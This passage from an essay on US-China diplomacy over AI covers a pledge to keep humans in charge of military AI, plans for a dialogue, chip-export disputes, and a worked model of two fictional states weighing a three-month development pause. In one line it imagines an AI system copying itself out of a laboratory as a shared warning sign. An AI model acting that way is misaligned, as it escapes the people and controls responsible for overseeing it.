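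In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower agreement that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. That promise needed less interpretation because what counts as a nuclear launch is clear. The new understanding covers far more decisions, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work.

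*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), reported that the United States and China had set the next round of their dialogue for 27 November, with preparations under way inside the trade talks. It is unclear whether the round took place or produced anything. Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in 财新网 (Caixin) on 24 November, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the dialogue closer to the Call's demand for testing.

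Placing AI inside the trade talks gives the dialogue regular meetings and the involvement of senior leaders, but exposes it to trade disputes. In November the United States imposed new limits on China's access to advanced chips, which LawAI had proposed trading for slower development. China's commerce ministry said the limits violated the presidents' agreement and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended a pause on China's mineral export curbs. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reads this as a sign that Beijing wanted to keep the truce for the time being. The presidents were due to meet again in Florida in December.

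### A first step or an empty one

It is hard to find an act that would breach the Call. Its signatories only welcome, call for or explore things, so a government could endorse it, pass no law, attend no meeting and still be consistent with every line. The American and Chinese accounts contain much less about what the future should look like, but they include an exchange in November and a channel. If November passed without an exchange, or nobody ever connected the channel, anyone could see that the governments had not done what they announced, although neither failure would slow any training run.

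Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives the president more freedom to approve talks. If Chan is right, the talks may be easiest to hold while American leaders see the least need to limit AI.

The case for a minimal agreement is that rivals can agree on warning signs and brakes without liking or trusting each other. They would list events that alarm them both, such as an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory, and what each must do when one occurs. They would send the warning through the channel and use a short pause as the brake.

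The worked model gives this argument some support. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, Norland wanted a freeze and Sudria wanted to develop. Suppose they could instead pause for three months, losing 2 points each, while engineers halved the risk. Developing at once is worth 80 points to Sudria and 0 to Norland, while developing after the pause is worth 88 and 48 respectively. Both prefer the pause to developing at once, although they still disagree about a freeze. Sudria would accept the pause as long as it lowered the risk by more than one percentage point.

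Some trust is still necessary. Suppose Sudria would lose another 20 points if Norland trained in secret during the pause. Sudria would then agree to stop only if it put the chance of cheating below 40%. Satellites or inspectors might be enough to meet that low standard. But the dispute about values would return after the three months. With the risk down to 5%, Sudria would want to resume, while Norland's ministers, who can place their limit only somewhere between 4% and 8%, would be undecided.

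The September texts provide the beginnings of a warning system, but they don't oblige anyone to stop anything. The Call would have an institution convene states, and the channel would let two governments talk. Bessent's view makes an obligation to stop harder to add. He told CNBC that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". A government that sees speed as its protection would need strong evidence of a shared danger before it agreed to pause, even for three months.
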